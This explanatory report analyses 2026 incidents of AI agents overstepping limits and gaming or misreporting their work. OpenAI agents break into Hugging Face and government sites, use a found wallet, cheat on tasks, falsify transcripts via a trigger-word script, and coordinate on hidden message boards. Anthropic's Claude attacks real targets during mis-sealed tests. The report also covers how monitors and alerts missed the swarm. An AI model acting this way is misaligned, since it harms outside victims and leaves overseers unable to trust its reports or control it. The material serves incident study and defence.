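The evidence also comes disproportionately from careless attackers. Snorre found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels, and remarks that state-sponsored operators presumably know how to secure a dashboard. The Cairn campaign is known only because its operator failed to secure one. These figures would not include anyone who ran the same software behind a password against better-chosen targets.

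## Was the Hugging Face attack a one-off?

No other known case involves hundreds of agents working together, without orders, to break into another company's live systems. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, and in that sense it was. But the agents' individual actions were much less unusual. Other OpenAI agents had already set up message boards on strangers' websites and got into government systems, and Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations during tests. What these cases imply about future swarms depends on whether they share causes with the July attack.

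### Message boards on other people's websites

In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used a German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. Willison's timeline begins on 24 May, when the agents started posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant site for German software developers. A moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but resumed briefly in early July. All the edits before July came at least two weeks before other agents started the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

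The agents used other sites too. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own agent and told it to look for the odd names and stock phrases the OpenAI agents used. He was sharing new sites within hours of the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and his group of volunteers has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits. The agents also exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics on simple text-sharing sites.

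Most of this did little harm. Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, judged that it fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. The agents went further in one case Nolan describes, collecting access keys that people had left exposed online and using them to query an FBI database of crime statistics. The statistics were public, so the keys only got the agents past restrictions on automated visitors. The attack on Hugging Face also began with exposed credentials but went much further.

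Accounts differ on whether these agents broke out of their computing environments. Fetterman writes that they did. Nolan reports that researchers think they were a separate swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed them to use the web. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the firm Asymmetric Security, found that agents used outside services to get full web access despite the limits of their sandbox. Most likely, OpenAI gave them restricted access, perhaps enough to read pages, and they found ways to widen it.

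### Break-ins during research tasks

Some of the agents moved from sharing answers to getting into systems. Majid and colleagues reproduce a wiki message of 21 June in which an agent asked for exact Australian prescription figures and for the technical names needed to request them from the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the government's health statistics agency.

*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises the non-profit Transluce's reconstruction of the attack on the agency. The agents had to answer questions about Australia and could not find what they needed in public sources. After a security service blocked two of their attempts on the main site, they turned to a pre-production server, which developers use to test changes, and got past its filters against automated visitors. They downloaded unpublished statistics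 but no patient data. Transluce attributes this attack, and a similar one on the data service Data USA, to the swarm that used the German wiki. Transluce could not determine whose agents scanned a University of New Mexico digital library for weaknesses after failing to download a file.

Agents also broke into a Medicare data portal on 18 June. Services Australia runs the portal, and the agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the portal held private information but that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Press reports do not always separate this breach from the one at the statistics agency. They also do not establish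 whether one agent or several breached the portal, and early accounts of the Hugging Face attack wrongly described a single attacker.

These break-ins are the strongest evidence that the July attack was not a fluke. The agents had been assigned to look up statistics, so agents can start breaking into systems without being given a hacking test full of impossible tasks. A question they could not answer and a weakly protected server seem to have been enough. Adrian Culley, a security engineer whom Deutscher quotes, says the agents' model "treated an access restriction as an obstacle rather than a boundary". However, these break-ins were much shallower than the one at Hugging Face.

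Majid and colleagues found signs of a wider search, including probes of websites belonging to two US government agencies, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The probes don't show that the agents got in, but the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. They worked for only 48 hours and only from public data, and some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. The firm also could not determine whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately (The Straits Times, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, 2026).

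### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a public page. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the cases occurred between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June. The list covers any agent that ignored instructions or did something its developers would not have wanted, so it includes many cases that are clearly not attacks.

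In one of the cases OpenAI rated critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its output several times raised the question of whether this was ethical, but the model continued. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the training may have rewarded the intrusion. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, suspects that the same kind of grading error led to the Hugging Face attack.

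In another case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. The model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that anyone could have stolen them. Sol is a commercial model, so this behaviour was not limited to prototypes that OpenAI never meant to release.

The latest case came after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls. A model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The attempt seems to have harmed no one outside OpenAI, but it had little to do with impossible hacking tasks or a leaky software store.

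### Claude in misconfigured tests

Anthropic found its cases by searching transcripts of its hacking tests. It began this review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). One Claude model had got into a production database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

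Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that Anthropic therefore calls its cases a containment failure and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which agents used a zero-day to get out.

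That is a fair distinction, because a model that thinks it is attacking a practice target has not decided to break a rule. But it does not excuse every case. An older Claude model kept attacking after it suspected that the target was real, according to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* (2026). Many of the July agents also knowingly broke rules.

The reports describe individual Claude models and don't mention a swarm. The partner's mistake also can't explain every incident outside OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute has separately reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests, and Meta has disclosed an escape.

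### METR's 44 incidents

METR had gathered dozens of cases of misbehaviour before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes any case in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and many of these are cheating on a task, with no outside victim. METR's total of 44 therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which cites it as proof that the attack "isn't a one-off".

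METR scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and on deception. It found some of both in 25 of the 44 cases. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

The 44 incidents show that agents from several companies will overstep to finish a task, but they are poor evidence that agents tend to form swarms, because METR did not score coordination.

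| Case | Did several agents coordinate? | Were outsiders harmed? | Does it share a cause with July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki and other sites, mostly May to July | Yes, thousands on the wiki | Slightly, through unwanted posts and use of other people's keys | Largely: agents short of answers improvised a shared channel |
| Australian statistics agency and Data USA | Yes, according to Transluce | Yes, in Australia, where agents took unpublished statistics | Largely, though the tasks were research |
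| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Not established | Yes, though agents reached no individual medical records | Probably: the agent was working on a similar research task |
| OpenAI's 19 cases, January to October | Not in the three described above | In some, including the hospital data and the wallet | Partly: several involve pressing on past a known limit |
| Anthropic's four cases | No sign of it | Yes, including malware on 15 systems | Partly: safeguards were off, but a mistake had opened the way out |
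| METR's 44 incidents | Not scored | Not scored | Partly: agents overstepped to complete tasks |

### What changed during training

OpenAI's training records help show whether the July behaviour was an accident of one test or something its models had learned. After the attack, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training for signs of misbehaviour. Besides the rise in out-of-bounds probing, it found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the internal research model. The probing was especially common when tools the agents expected were missing or broken.

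The trend in communication is less simple, because serious unauthorised messages rose sharply while the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed level. This is possible when serious messages are a small share of the total. For example, if 100 in every 10,000 transcripts contained an unauthorised message throughout the run, but the number with a serious one rose from one to ten, the overall rate would stay flat while serious cases grew tenfold. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they remained a small share.

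OpenAI also explains how agents might have learned this. Some left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test whether they could write there. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began to collaborate. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training with its official tool for teamwork, where cooperation earns rewards. It gives a made-up example in which an agent hides the answer to one test question, and a request for the answer to another, inside a web address. The German wiki and the July message board both look like the same habit on a larger scale.

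OpenAI says improvised channels appeared in rare cases during the training of "some OpenAI models", including but not limited to the internal research model. The company began training several new research models in May and June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said its unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz takes this to mean either that the problem extends beyond the models exposed to the message board or that OpenAI did not roll back the other exposed models.

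These trends have an advantage over incident counts, because a rise within a run cannot come from looking harder if OpenAI reviewed the early and late parts in the same way. But OpenAI chose these runs because they led to the attack, and anyone who works backwards from a disaster is likely to find something that was getting worse. Taking the same measurements from runs that produced better-behaved models would show whether the rise is normal. The agents may also have become more skilled during training, and so found more openings without becoming more willing to use them.

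Together with the outside cases, the records suggest that agents from several companies will knowingly cross a boundary when it keeps them from getting a result. Large groups of agents that organise themselves without permission are so far known only from OpenAI, which had rewarded teamwork, left shared services open to its agents and run them in very large numbers. Another company that did all of this might well see the same behaviour, but nobody has shown that yet.

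### How far to trust the counts

The cases can't simply be added together because some overlap, such as those involving the many websites that one swarm used. OpenAI did not name the government whose hospital data its model took, so outsiders cannot tell whether that case is also one of the Australian breaches.

The cases may be concentrated in May and June because OpenAI was then training several models in environments with faulty limits. If so, they should become rarer now that the company has changed those environments. The concentration may instead reflect which months people have searched. The estimated start of the activity on outside websites depends heavily on who looked. Fetterman puts it in June, Willison's timeline has test posts from 11 May, and Majid and colleagues investigated activity going back to March.

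Anthropic's search shows how more effort turns up more cases. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August, while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

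This is the only count here for which we know how many transcripts were searched, and it is fairly reassuring about Anthropic. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, so the count doesn't mean that Claude attacks someone once in 120 million attempts. A reviewer built on the same family of models might also miss the same problems as the agents it was checking.

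Companies have a large say in what the public hears. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said that the wiki case resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model, so the law may not require disclosure either.

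A company's openness can therefore make it look worse than its competitors. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and three come from OpenAI. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones it thought most interesting. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

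The published cases show that the July attack was not the only one of its kind, but they cannot show how often agents misbehave or whether they are doing so more often. Future counts may be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI says it now blocks its models from the live internet during training and testing. If that works, outside researchers will find fewer traces on public websites even if agents are still looking for ways around their limits. Evidence of any change in the agents' behavior will be in OpenAI's own monitoring records.

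## What many agents can do that one cannot

A count of past attacks does not show whether a swarm is more dangerous than its agents would be separately. On one view, a swarm only does faster, and at greater expense, what a single patient agent could do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expressed a similar view in November. It said that AI had made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but that the tools their agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On the other view, agents that share what they learn can succeed where the same number working separately would fail.

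Tests of single agents will miss some of the danger if swarms have abilities that one agent lacks. If swarms only save time, a developer can learn most of what a swarm could do by giving one agent longer to work.

### Searching in parallel

The simplest advantage of using many agents is that only one has to succeed. If each of n independent agents finds a flaw with probability p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each agent has a 0.2% chance, an average of one success in 500 runs, then 700 agents all miss the flaw with probability 0.998^700, or about 25%, and at least one finds it about 75% of the time.

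A single agent that made 700 independent attempts in a row would also have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, so parallel search by itself saves time but doesn't make the agents more skilled. The time saved can still decide whether an attack works, because agents run out of budget and defenders fix flaws.

Copies of one model are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they have had the same training and tend to try and overlook the same things. The July agents' work overlapped even though they had different tasks, had read different material, and chose their words partly at random. Wijk and colleagues quote the chief organiser's reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Nobody has measured the overlap, but a few hypothetical cases show how much it could matter. In each case, an agent picked at random has the same 0.2% chance as before.

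| Assumption about the 700 agents | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| All are independent | 75% |
| They form 100 groups of seven, and everyone in a group tries the same things | 18% |
| There is a 50% chance that the model cannot find this kind of flaw at all; otherwise each agent has a 0.4% chance | 47% |
| There is a 90% chance that the model cannot find it; otherwise each agent has a 2% chance | 10% |

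Agents can reduce duplication by dividing the work, as the July organiser tried to do. Dividing the work does not help when every copy has the same blind spot, and 7,000 agents would then do no better than 700. An attacker could get around some blind spots by mixing models from different companies, but nearly all the July agents ran on one model.

### Sharing a discovery

If 700 agents search separately, an average of 1.4 find the flaw. If the first to succeed posts its method where the others can use it, all 700 can get in whenever one does, and the average number with access rises to about 528.

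Sharing helps even more when an attack has several steps. Suppose there are three steps, and each agent gets one attempt at each step it reaches, with a 0.2% chance of success. An agent working alone has to succeed at all three, and the chance that any of 700 such agents does so is about one in 180,000. If the agents share what they find, one success at a step lets all of them move on to the next. The chance that at least one agent succeeds at a given step is about 75%, so the chance of completing all three is about 43%.

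Real attacks do not follow this model closely. In July, one agent, 38148c, found both the working credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. That would be very unlikely if every agent had the same tiny chance at each step, so some agents were probably better placed than others. But a different agent, JAN183411, worked out how to run commands on those servers, when the group already had the files and credentials from the earlier steps.

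The agents' method for falsifying their transcripts shows how quickly a discovery could spread and improve. Late in the afternoon of 9 July, the agent GSTX announced that it could add invented text to the start of a command's recorded result, and posted the code. A background program watched for a chosen trigger word and inserted the false text whenever a command contained it. Several agents reproduced this, and one called C5DFB extended it to the exit code, which reports whether a command succeeded. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had altered results in their own transcripts. They were also dividing up the remaining problems, such as how to suppress the real result instead of adding to it.

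A shared mistake can spread in the same way. The agents falsely believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and this belief shaped most of their projects. They never corrected it, probably because no agent could come back after submitting its work and describe how the scorer had treated it. They did drop their theory that memory shortages caused the resets, probably because agents could see resets happen and compare what they saw.

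### Handing work on

A long attack may exhaust a single agent's budget, and the agent can lose track of what it is doing long before that. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) says agents have difficulty keeping a coherent strategy over many steps and deciding when to switch to another line of attack. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) The paper says agents have similar trouble writing software and using websites.

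Good notes let a fresh agent continue where another stopped. The agent that became the chief organiser received PHASEONE10841's findings, saw that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, and decided not to check that code again. Agents also stored copies of their notes on the message board so that the notes would survive a reset.

The notes also carried errors, including the false belief about the scorer. A new agent without notes might have made the same mistake, or it might have just submitted its answer.

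An agent can build on another's work even if the two have never been in contact. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind in a compromised system. RAND warns that when owners have only partly repaired a system, agents may be able to exploit it faster and more cheaply than tests suggest. The original intruder could be an agent outside the swarm or a human.

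### What the speed costs

In an interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, Brown gives an example in which four agents take half the time of one and cost twice as much. The cost of a larger team depends on why four agents are only twice as fast. Some of the work may have to be done in order. If that is true of a third of the job and the agents can split the rest perfectly, four agents need 1/3 + (2/3)/4 = 1/2 of the time one agent takes. With 700 agents, the job would still take slightly more than a third of that time and cost about 234 times as much as with one.

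Hacking includes some work that agents can do in parallel and some that must be done in order. Agents can scan a thousand web addresses at once, but they must steal a password before they can use it. Fetterman therefore says that a swarm's gains depend on how far the agents can split the task and how well they coordinate, though he thinks early evidence suggests that swarms suit cyberattacks.

OpenAI's best-known success with teams of agents is the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem. According to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Xu Chao's Chinese account of the interview, Brown thinks the use of many agents contributed at most 10% of that result and the strength of the underlying model mattered far more. The agents lost effort to repeated work and communication, and each had only part of the information. Together they used about 130 billion tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes,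 or an average of 13 million each.

Smaller teams also use many tokens. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites Anthropic's report that a team of its agents used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. According to the review, teams search more widely. But the single agent could make three full attempts with the same number of tokens. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 66% of the time, so a team would have to succeed more often than that to show that teamwork helped.

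### What the July agents achieved together

Wijk and colleagues think that in the July swarm, the agents on the message board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

The most convincing examples are experiments that shut down or endangered the agent running them, such as the scripts that volunteer agents left behind to report on the scorer. The first attempts caused false alarms because agents triggered their own scripts by touching the file that contained the answer. Later attempts showed only that something had read the file. After one script revealed part of the scorer's command, other volunteers used that information to target their own scripts more precisely. A lone agent could have left the same script, but it would have shut down before learning anything from the result.

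If a lone agent tests whether an action will destroy its environment and it does, the agent can't finish its task. A swarm loses only one agent, and the others learn to avoid the action. People who direct swarms could use this too, for example by letting one agent set off an alarm so that the rest know what to avoid.

The other milestones less clearly required more than one agent. The agents built easier versions of many of the test's target programs and loaded them into the software store's cache, where it keeps copies of files. They also gained administrator access to the store, maintained a shared route to the internet and developed the methods for falsifying transcripts. A single agent with enough time might have managed some of this, though mistakes with the transcript methods disabled several agents.

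The agents' largest projects still failed. They loaded the easier programs into the cache but never got the store to deliver them in place of the originals. They also found no way to remove earlier entries from a transcript. The agent assigned to find a schedule or a harmless trigger for the resets made little progress. More agents gave the swarm more attempts, but this didn't help much when every attempt depended on access that none of them had or on a pattern that may not have existed.

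Wijk and colleagues leave the break-in at Hugging Face off their list of milestones, although they call the message board's role in it critical. Individual agents found the main ways in, and hundreds of others learned of them through the board. Nobody tested whether one agent could have got as far with the same total budget. Wijk and colleagues also relied on a model's summaries to judge milestones, and they suspect the model exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

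### Single agents against teams in tests

Researchers have made more controlled comparisons using capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. These comparisons involve small, human-designed teams of agents, so they are better evidence about dividing roles than about hundreds of agents with a message board.

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (May 2026) found that teams of agents worked more systematically than single agents, especially when one agent acted as planner. Single agents often took steps that looked sensible individually but did not add up to a plan. The researchers built agents of increasing complexity and tested them on 30 web-hacking challenges covering 14 kinds of flaw. None of the challenges had published solutions, so a model could not have learned the answers in training.

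A month earlier, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) had compared existing systems for automated penetration testing and found that most of those using one agent did about as well on easy challenges as the strongest systems using several. The researchers noted that this contrasted sharply with academic enthusiasm for teams of agents, and they searched the systems' code and logs for the reasons.

It is a little uncertain which systems in that comparison were single agents. Some were built on commercial coding tools such as Claude Code, whose internal workings are not public. The researchers counted these as single agents unless the developers had explicitly defined others, but such tools may start helper agents of their own. They also counted one system as a single agent because it stopped, with or without the answer, before it would have called on other agents.

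The two results are compatible. An easy challenge may take only a few steps, which one good agent can keep track of, so a planner adds little. A longer attack gives an agent more chances to lose track. If this explanation is right, teams partly make up for a weakness in individual agents, and their advantage on any given task should shrink as models get better at planning for themselves.

Such comparisons must also account for the extra computation that a team uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks. Raising a model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, required no special skill from the operator, and showed AISI no sign of the gains levelling off. A team of ten agents with 10 million tokens each uses as much computation as one agent with 100 million,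 so any advantage it has over a single agent with 10 million may come from the extra computation rather than from teamwork.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks where it can measure how far an attacker gets. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. The best single run of any model in that comparison reached 22. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

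By the summer, the strongest models were close to completing this range. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind about 5% of July's attacking agents, nearly completed it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, averaged 17. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

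The designers of The Last Ones included a route for an attacker to find, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, the NCSC reviewed its design, and it follows many practices that security experts recommend. AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had got through the range without human help.

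| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which does not prove that it always would, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of twelve successes in twelve attempts.

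Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools rather than just working through a list of known attacks. AISI had not seen this behavior on its ranges before. The July agents did much of the same together, but they attacked a real company and these models attacked a test range, so nobody can compare the results directly.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared three models, not different numbers of agents, and its abstract does not specify whether a run used one agent or several. A large swarm is very unlikely, because a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, which would leave 700 agents less than two cents an hour each. Each success therefore probably came from one agent or a small team, and the results are not evidence that swarms add anything.

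The Zero Energy results are evidence of how fast the models themselves have improved. Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model in July, failed every attempt. A model released in September passed in every run that finished, and its successor did so in about a third of the time and for 40% of the cost. OpenAI may already have had some of this ability internally in July, and AISI did not test the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

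Other tests found smaller improvements. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compared the September model with Sol. On short, separate tasks, success rates rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. Sol already succeeded so often that these tasks could show little improvement. A long attack shows the difference between models more clearly because small failure rates compound. An agent that succeeds at each of 30 steps 94% of the time completes all 30 only about 16% of the time.

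A later model working alone may be able to do what once took a group, which would make coordination less important for attacking any given target. But people can also run many copies of that model, and none of these tests shows what several hundred copies of GPT-6.2 Astra could do together.

### Networks with defenders

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the Zero Energy tests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a mistake in setting up the range gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

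A monitored network might be much harder to attack. Trying a hundred passwords or scanning every machine on a real network might raise an alarm, and the attacker could then lose all the access gained so far. In a simulation without defenders, the attacker loses only time. AISI has said that its earlier ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and that attackers are not penalized for setting off alerts.

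At least on Irregular's tests, models' ability to avoid detection has not kept up with their ability to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of the evasion tasks, and Sol at 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result for the same model, because a network can follow many recommended practices and still have more openings than a fully hardened target.

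Weak monitoring may not catch even a noisy agent. When AISI let AI agents look for flaws in a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of their activity as a security event. That is one product in one exercise, but many companies have nothing better. RAND recommends adding active defenders to future tests, partly because models may soon solve every static challenge.

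Such tests would also show whether using more agents helps or harms an attacker who is being monitored. Adding agents raises the chance of finding a way in, but also the chance of being detected. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of finding a way in and a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm that exposes the whole group, 700 independent agents have a 75% chance of finding a way in and the same chance of being exposed. If each agent's chance of raising an alarm is 1%, the 700 agents have less than one chance in a thousand of escaping notice, compared with 99% for a single agent.

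## Who noticed the attacks, and how late

OpenAI's agents set off alarms. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board, about 54 days before staff began stopping the tests.

A delay like that can happen because people see no sign of trouble, misunderstand the signs they see, or understand them and still don't act. Agents that hid better would mainly make the first failure more likely. A company can correct the other two without any new way of finding agents. The July case therefore supports the fear of a hidden swarm more strongly if people saw no sign of trouble than if they misunderstood the signs or failed to act on them.

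### From the first sighting to the shutdown

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI, and the judgement in the last column follows from its account and Hugging Face's.

| Date | What people or their tools noticed | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI reports | Not understanding or not acting |
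| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | Let the test continue | Not acting |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that intruders had administrator control of the software store | Rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July | Not understanding |
| 8–18 July | Nothing that OpenAI reports | Nothing | Not seeing |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's tools picked up signs of an intrusion | Cut the agents off on 13 July | Not acting quickly, or not understanding |
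| 16–17 July | OpenAI learned that someone had attacked Hugging Face | Asked whether the attack affected its own data | Not understanding |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Not acting quickly |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have seen the beginning. According to the company's timeline, agents wrote a file of their own to the store on 20 April, about five weeks before the sighting in May. OpenAI describes that sighting in one sentence, without identifying the team or saying whom the team told. The team may not have realised that the agents were supposed to work alone, or it may have realised and done nothing.

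The clearest failure to act came on 27 June, after an alert for a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services it can connect to. Staff worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the staff expected a hacking test to set off hacking alarms. They may also not have known how bad things were. Agents had gained administrator access the day before, and OpenAI does not say whether the staff had discovered this.

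The outage a week later gave staff much stronger evidence, including an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the store offline, fixed the flaw and reported it to the store's developer. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached those leaders. The repairs closed the routes that agents had used, but none of the repairs OpenAI lists would have detected new messages. Agents started the next board less than three days after the rebuilt store came online.

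OpenAI reports no alert for the next 11 days, until 19 July, although its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. The whole break-in at Hugging Face took place in that period. The alert on the 19th was about unusual requests concerning accounts and permissions, made while agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that this attack played no part in the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped when Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might never have received an alert.

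Even on 19 July, staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, broke out onto the machine that hosted their environment and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them. All three alerts fell on a weekend, which may have slowed the response, but OpenAI doesn't mention staffing.

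### How the two companies made the connection

After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. OpenAI dates the contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, dates it to 16 July. OpenAI had no alert pointing to its own agents at that point, but it had reason to wonder whether they were involved, because less than two weeks earlier it had found agents breaking into its own software store.

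On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face also said that it had come across the same account, and the network name of OpenAI's software store, in its own investigation.

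Somebody at OpenAI noticed part of the problem in May, about 43 days before the agents started the July board and 54 days before the shutdown. During the last 11 days the agents made little effort to avoid OpenAI's staff, so hiding doesn't explain that part of the delay either. A firmer response in June might have prevented the attack, which supports the view that it was a containment failure with known remedies. But the company missed a very noisy swarm for 11 days, which gives little reassurance that it would notice a quieter one.

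### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, without help from OpenAI. The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents were inside for about 58 hours. OpenAI's own alert came six days later.

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signs of an attack from everyday noise in its security alerts, and credits this system with flagging the intrusion by connecting several signals. Two summaries of the company's later technical account disagree about how well the system worked at the time. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security firm SecureLayer7, says it connected the signals but failed to raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. According to noze, nobody had put the signals together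 while the attack was running.

Hugging Face mainly failed to act if Hatagale is right, or to understand what was happening if noze is right. The company's first statement fits Hatagale's version slightly better, because it says that connected signals exposed the intrusion. It also says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody was paged promptly on the Saturday.

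Each early sign was also weak. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack for the Cloud Security Alliance, explains in a SANS article that each of the first probes fell below the threshold for alerting a person. Important actions were also rare. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of about 17,600 actions, or 0.3%, took data out.

### Detection times elsewhere

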